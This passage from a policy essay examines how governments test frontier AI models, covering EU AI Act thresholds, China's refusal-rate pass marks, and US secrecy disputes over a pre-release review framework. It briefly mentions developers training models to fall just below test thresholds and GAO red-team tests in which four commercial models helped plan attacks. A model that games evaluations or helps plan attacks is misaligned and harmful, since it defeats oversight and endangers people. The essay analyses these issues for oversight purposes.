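A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and fall just below the threshold, while one with 120 billion weights would be just above it. The two models might be almost equally capable, so the Act also allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold. Developers can use the threshold to work out early on that they will probably have to test a model, but it is of little use for predicting what the tests will find.

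The developer does most of the testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign must report to the Commission's AI Office and must normally bring in independent evaluators as well.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and request access to it, a power that UK AISI lacks. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

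The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security use. A company can't avoid its duties for a commercial model just because an army is also a customer. But a targeting system built only for that army would be outside the Act, and its testing would be up to the national government.

A company could follow the Act carefully and still miss a danger that a government weapons laboratory would recognise, because the Act doesn't provide secret knowledge. The public may also learn little from the results, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and security information in what developers send it.

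### What is known about China

China has required some tests before release since August 2023. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets pass marks. Testers ask the service at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. A national standard based on this work took effect in November 2025.

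These questions cover 31 risks, mainly from content such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. Under the document, companies should also pay attention to malicious software and chemical and biological weapons, but there is no separate pass mark for these. A 10% failure rate that may be tolerable for mildly offensive answers would be far too high for instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent.

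In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of how much leading models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. This was a research report, so it doesn't show that the Chinese government requires such tests before a model's release.

Much less is public about how China tests military AI. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations weapons talks, the government called for better safety assessment of military AI and for humans to keep control of weapons, but it didn't explain how Chinese forces test their own systems. China also appears not to have published rules as detailed as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 or Britain's JSP 936. Foreign governments can test the models that Chinese companies release openly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they can't learn from this how a version that the military has retrained in secret would behave.

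## Can a test be trusted when its methods and results are secret?

When a government keeps a test secret, outsiders have to accept the result without seeing how the testers reached it. Foreigners have long been in this position with China's military AI. Most Americans have been in it since June 2026 too, because their government has stopped publishing assessments of frontier models. Parts of these tests have to stay secret, but officials have also withheld rules and decisions that would probably be of little use to an attacker. Withholding them makes mistakes and favouritism much harder to detect.

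### The case for secrecy

Publishing test questions can irreversibly contaminate training data. A government with only 50 good questions about a classified subject, and few people cleared to write more, could lose years of work by publishing them. In a weapons test, the answers may be state secrets, so even a short extract could help someone build the weapon.

Publishing detailed results can show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to cheat, because they can't train a model to fall just below a threshold they don't know.

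On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's operational test office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, individually harmless details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". AI probably does increase this risk, since a team of analysts would once have needed months to read so much. But the reports had been public for years, so any serious adversary could already have copied them.

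Officials who are unsure whether to publish a secret also have a sensible reason to wait, because they can't take it back afterwards.

### What secrecy costs

Testers make mistakes, and outsiders often find them. For example, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans were able to correct an important count in the 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory because they could read the volunteers' notebooks. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could last for years because so few people are allowed to examine it.

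Secrecy also makes it easier to manipulate results. Officials who dislike a company could let its model work for 100 million tokens and stop a rival's after 10 million. Both scores would be genuine, but the first model would look more dangerous. Officials who want to help a company could do the reverse, or withhold a bad result. Someone who saw only the scores could not detect the manipulation.

This worry has some basis in how the administration has treated AI companies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points to the administration's retaliation against a company that limited how its technology could be used. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is public record.

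Secrecy also deprives other researchers of information. Ellison and colleagues needed to see how models did on each biology question to show that many of the questions had become uninformative. Businesses and foreign governments also used the published assessments. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. Readers could check this estimate because CAISI explained its calculation.

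### The request for the framework

The dispute over how much secrecy is justified went to court in September 2026. In early August, the White House had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that Executive Order 14409 didn't require them to be published. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, a White House spokesperson said that the details being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

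Protect Democracy requested the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

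Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter of October 30 and its index. The government had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and would not release any part of them:

- **The framework itself:** seven pages, dated July 31.
- **A draft executive order on AI security:** seven pages, dated May 24. The government cited this as the record that covers the framework's legal authority.
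- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records, with 46 pages, that identify the "trusted partners" cleared to receive a model early.

Some of the government's reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. It argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. There is also a security reason to hide the names, since a foreign spy would want to know which companies hold a powerful hacking model. Governments commonly keep legal advice private, too.

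The argument for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government relied partly on the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, but reports in August had described the framework as unclassified. It may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Even so, the companies already have copies, and it is hard to believe that every one of the seven pages, including any instructions on how to apply, would cause grave damage if published. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

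### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and the Treasury and CISA help lead the work on the benchmark. But they are all part of the same administration and probably depend on the NSA for much of their technical knowledge.

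The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. It suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors examine a service, then officials decide whether to authorise it.

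Cloud companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. The research centres would not have this problem, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers' money. But they would be less independent of the government. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. An assessor that depends on the NSA for its budget may hesitate to tell the agency that its benchmark is faulty. A laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department would be a safer choice.

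The federation considers the added time and cost "manageable" because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This argument is convincing for repeating an automated test. UK AISI's runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took four days and probably cost about $2,000 in total. Another laboratory could easily repeat them within the 30 days the order allows.

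It is less convincing for anything more ambitious. An assessor that wanted to build its own test, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, would have to start months before the model arrived. It would also need AI chips on a classified network, which the intelligence agencies were already short of in May. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to fully support the Commerce Department's AI work, and calls for a new centre. That work is much broader than testing models, but the argument is still a reason to doubt that the existing centres have enough of the right people.

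Others disagree about whether to use outside testers at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But Theo Bearman, quoted by Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with new models. Dividing the work could meet both concerns. Private testers could look for jailbreaks, which rarely requires classified knowledge, and centres with security clearance could check the secret benchmark.

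### Gaps that outsiders can't see

The Congressional Research Service warned that testing could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Secrecy makes these gaps harder to detect.

Five major developers had agreed to CAISI's tests by May 2026, so a general refusal seems unlikely. But a company could still withhold a problematic model from testing, and the public wouldn't know. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that companies may keep their most capable models for internal use. He wants the NSA to test these models even if the companies don't plan to release them.

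Bearman wants the criteria to cover more than hacking, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and a model's ability to speed up AI research. CAISSI tests for biological and chemical risks separately, which partly fills this gap, but a bad result on those tests doesn't make a model "covered".

A bill from Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, would address all three gaps. It would require developers to give the NSA access before release, cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and allow 30 days for the review, extendable by another 30. An eight-week laboratory trial would fit within the 60-day maximum but leave only four days to analyse the results.

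Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delays. But the Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a similar proposal for CAISI, notes that such a deadline makes the requirement only as strong as the agency's capacity. If an understaffed agency missed the deadline, a dangerous model could be released.

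### The independence of CAISSI

CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has reportedly asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics worry officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration also planned in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Cairncross was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

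The administration says in its defence that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed a need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. This argument has some merit, because testers are of little use if nobody consults them, and CAISI's technical work had little influence on the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

CAISSI has never been fully independent, since the Commerce Secretary, who heads its parent department, is a political appointee. On August 19 the department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) says the new policy also drops commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration. The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) names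 NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, among the bodies whose data the public relies on.

None of these accounts shows that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding. If the centre still published its methods and scores, outsiders could look for signs of interference. Because it no longer does, it has no good way to prove that its findings are honest, even if they are.

### Ways to check secret work

Outside reviewers with security clearance can examine the test questions, records and reasoning without making them public. They are the best people to find a wrong answer key, a software fault or a conclusion that the data don't support. To check the key properly, they should answer the questions before seeing the official answers. However, they can do little if the agency ignores their advice, unless they can also report to someone outside it.

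**A second laboratory** can catch other errors, depending on what it repeats. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between checking how a developer carried out its assessment and applying independent methods. Suppose five of the 50 answers in a secret key are wrong, and officials treat any model that scores below 95% as safe. A model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, so officials will wrongly treat it as safe. A second laboratory that uses the same key will also get 90%. It could discover that the first laboratory had tested the wrong version or misreported the score, but it would need its own questions to expose the faulty key.

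Independent tests that use few questions reveal only large errors. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and each laboratory asks 50 different questions of similar difficulty, their scores could easily differ by up to 19 percentage points by chance. Using a second laboratory also gives spies another place to steal questions from.

**Legislative oversight** is better suited to catching political errors. Members of Congress are unlikely to spot a flawed test question about nerve agents, but they can ask why officials released a model after a bad result or blocked one after a good result. They can also order their own tests. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the covert tests in which GAO, Congress's auditor, got four commercial models to help plan attacks.

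How closely legislators examine secret tests may depend on which party controls Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and government technology. An opposition party has more reason both to look for suppressed results and to exaggerate what it finds.

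When testers use **published methods with secret questions**, any expert can look for flaws in the design, such as too low a token limit or unfair comparisons. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 evaluation did this in part. CAISI published its method alongside the scores, and two of the nine benchmarks contained questions it had reason to think no model had trained on. Outsiders still could not have checked the private questions for wrong answers.

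An agency can commit to a method without revealing it. Before a test, it would put the questions, settings and pass mark in one file, add a long random number so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish the file's hash. A cleared reviewer could later recompute the hash to check that nobody had changed the pass mark after seeing the score.

Delayed or summary publication makes it harder to hide a result and lets others correct misreadings of it. GAO finished its report on October 16 and released it on November 18, without the prompts or the methods it had used to get around the safeguards. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. The four developers responded in writing, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the models, which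 readers might otherwise have done.

UK AISI publishes results for named models, and OpenAI and Anthropic continue to send it new ones, which suggests that companies will volunteer their models despite the risk of bad publicity. But a published summary can come too late to affect a release, and readers can't verify what it leaves out.

### The Pentagon's test office as a precedent

The United States already has an office that judges secret systems independently. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and the Senate must confirm each director. The office is part of the Pentagon, so its staff can see classified data, but it doesn't answer to the people who develop the weapons. By law, major programmes generally can't move to full production until the director has reported on their operational tests to the defence secretary and Congress.

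Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress has used the office's reports to make funding decisions. For decades, the office described weapons' weaknesses in public reports and kept the most sensitive details in classified versions.

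CAISSI has none of these legal protections. A similar law could give it a confirmed director, a duty to report to Congress and a right to see the classified benchmark. The comparison has limits, because the Pentagon can decline to buy a weapon, but the company that owns a frontier model can sell it to others. A model may also change several times before an annual report appears.

An administration can significantly weaken an office even when the law protects it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half in 2025. Its annual reports are now available only to people with a military access card, although the law requires the office to publish them online. The director, Amy Henninger, had told senators in 2025 that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation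 by August 26.

### Which parts of a test need secrecy

Export controls show how a government can publish a rule and still keep its assessment methods secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that American officials have long kept these methods classified while publishing limits for encryption strength and computer performance, so that companies know when the rules apply. De Mooy proposes a similar public screen for AI models, based on computing power or broad kinds of ability.

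Developers could design a model to fall just below a public limit, as De Mooy acknowledges for computing power. This matters less if the limit only helps decide which models get the secret test and officials can still select models below it. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would expose some of the gaps that worry the Congressional Research Service.

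The table applies this approach to each part of a test.

| Part of the test | Keep secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions and answer keys | Yes, for as long as the knowledge is dangerous | They can help someone build a weapon |
| Harmless questions in a reusable benchmark | Yes, until the testers retire them | Publication would contaminate training data |
| Working jailbreaks, and the steps where a model helps most | Yes, at least until the developer has fixed the problem | Attackers could use them immediately |
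| Exact pass mark for a classified benchmark | Usually | Developers could train a model to score just below it |
| Kinds of ability that lead to a review | No | Developers need to know when to expect one |
| Number of questions and attempts, time limits and margin of error | Rarely | Experts need them to judge the result |
| Names of trusted partners | Sometimes | Spies could target them |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | Companies need to know whether they qualify, and others need to check for favouritism |
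| Length and outcome of a review | No, though a short delay may be justified | The public needs to know what the government decided |
| Legal authority and routes of appeal | No | A company can't challenge a decision without them |

Some results will need an exception. When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, even the news that such weaknesses existed could have helped an attacker. In such cases, officials could delay the public notice but tell the relevant congressional committees immediately and set a fixed date to reconsider publication.
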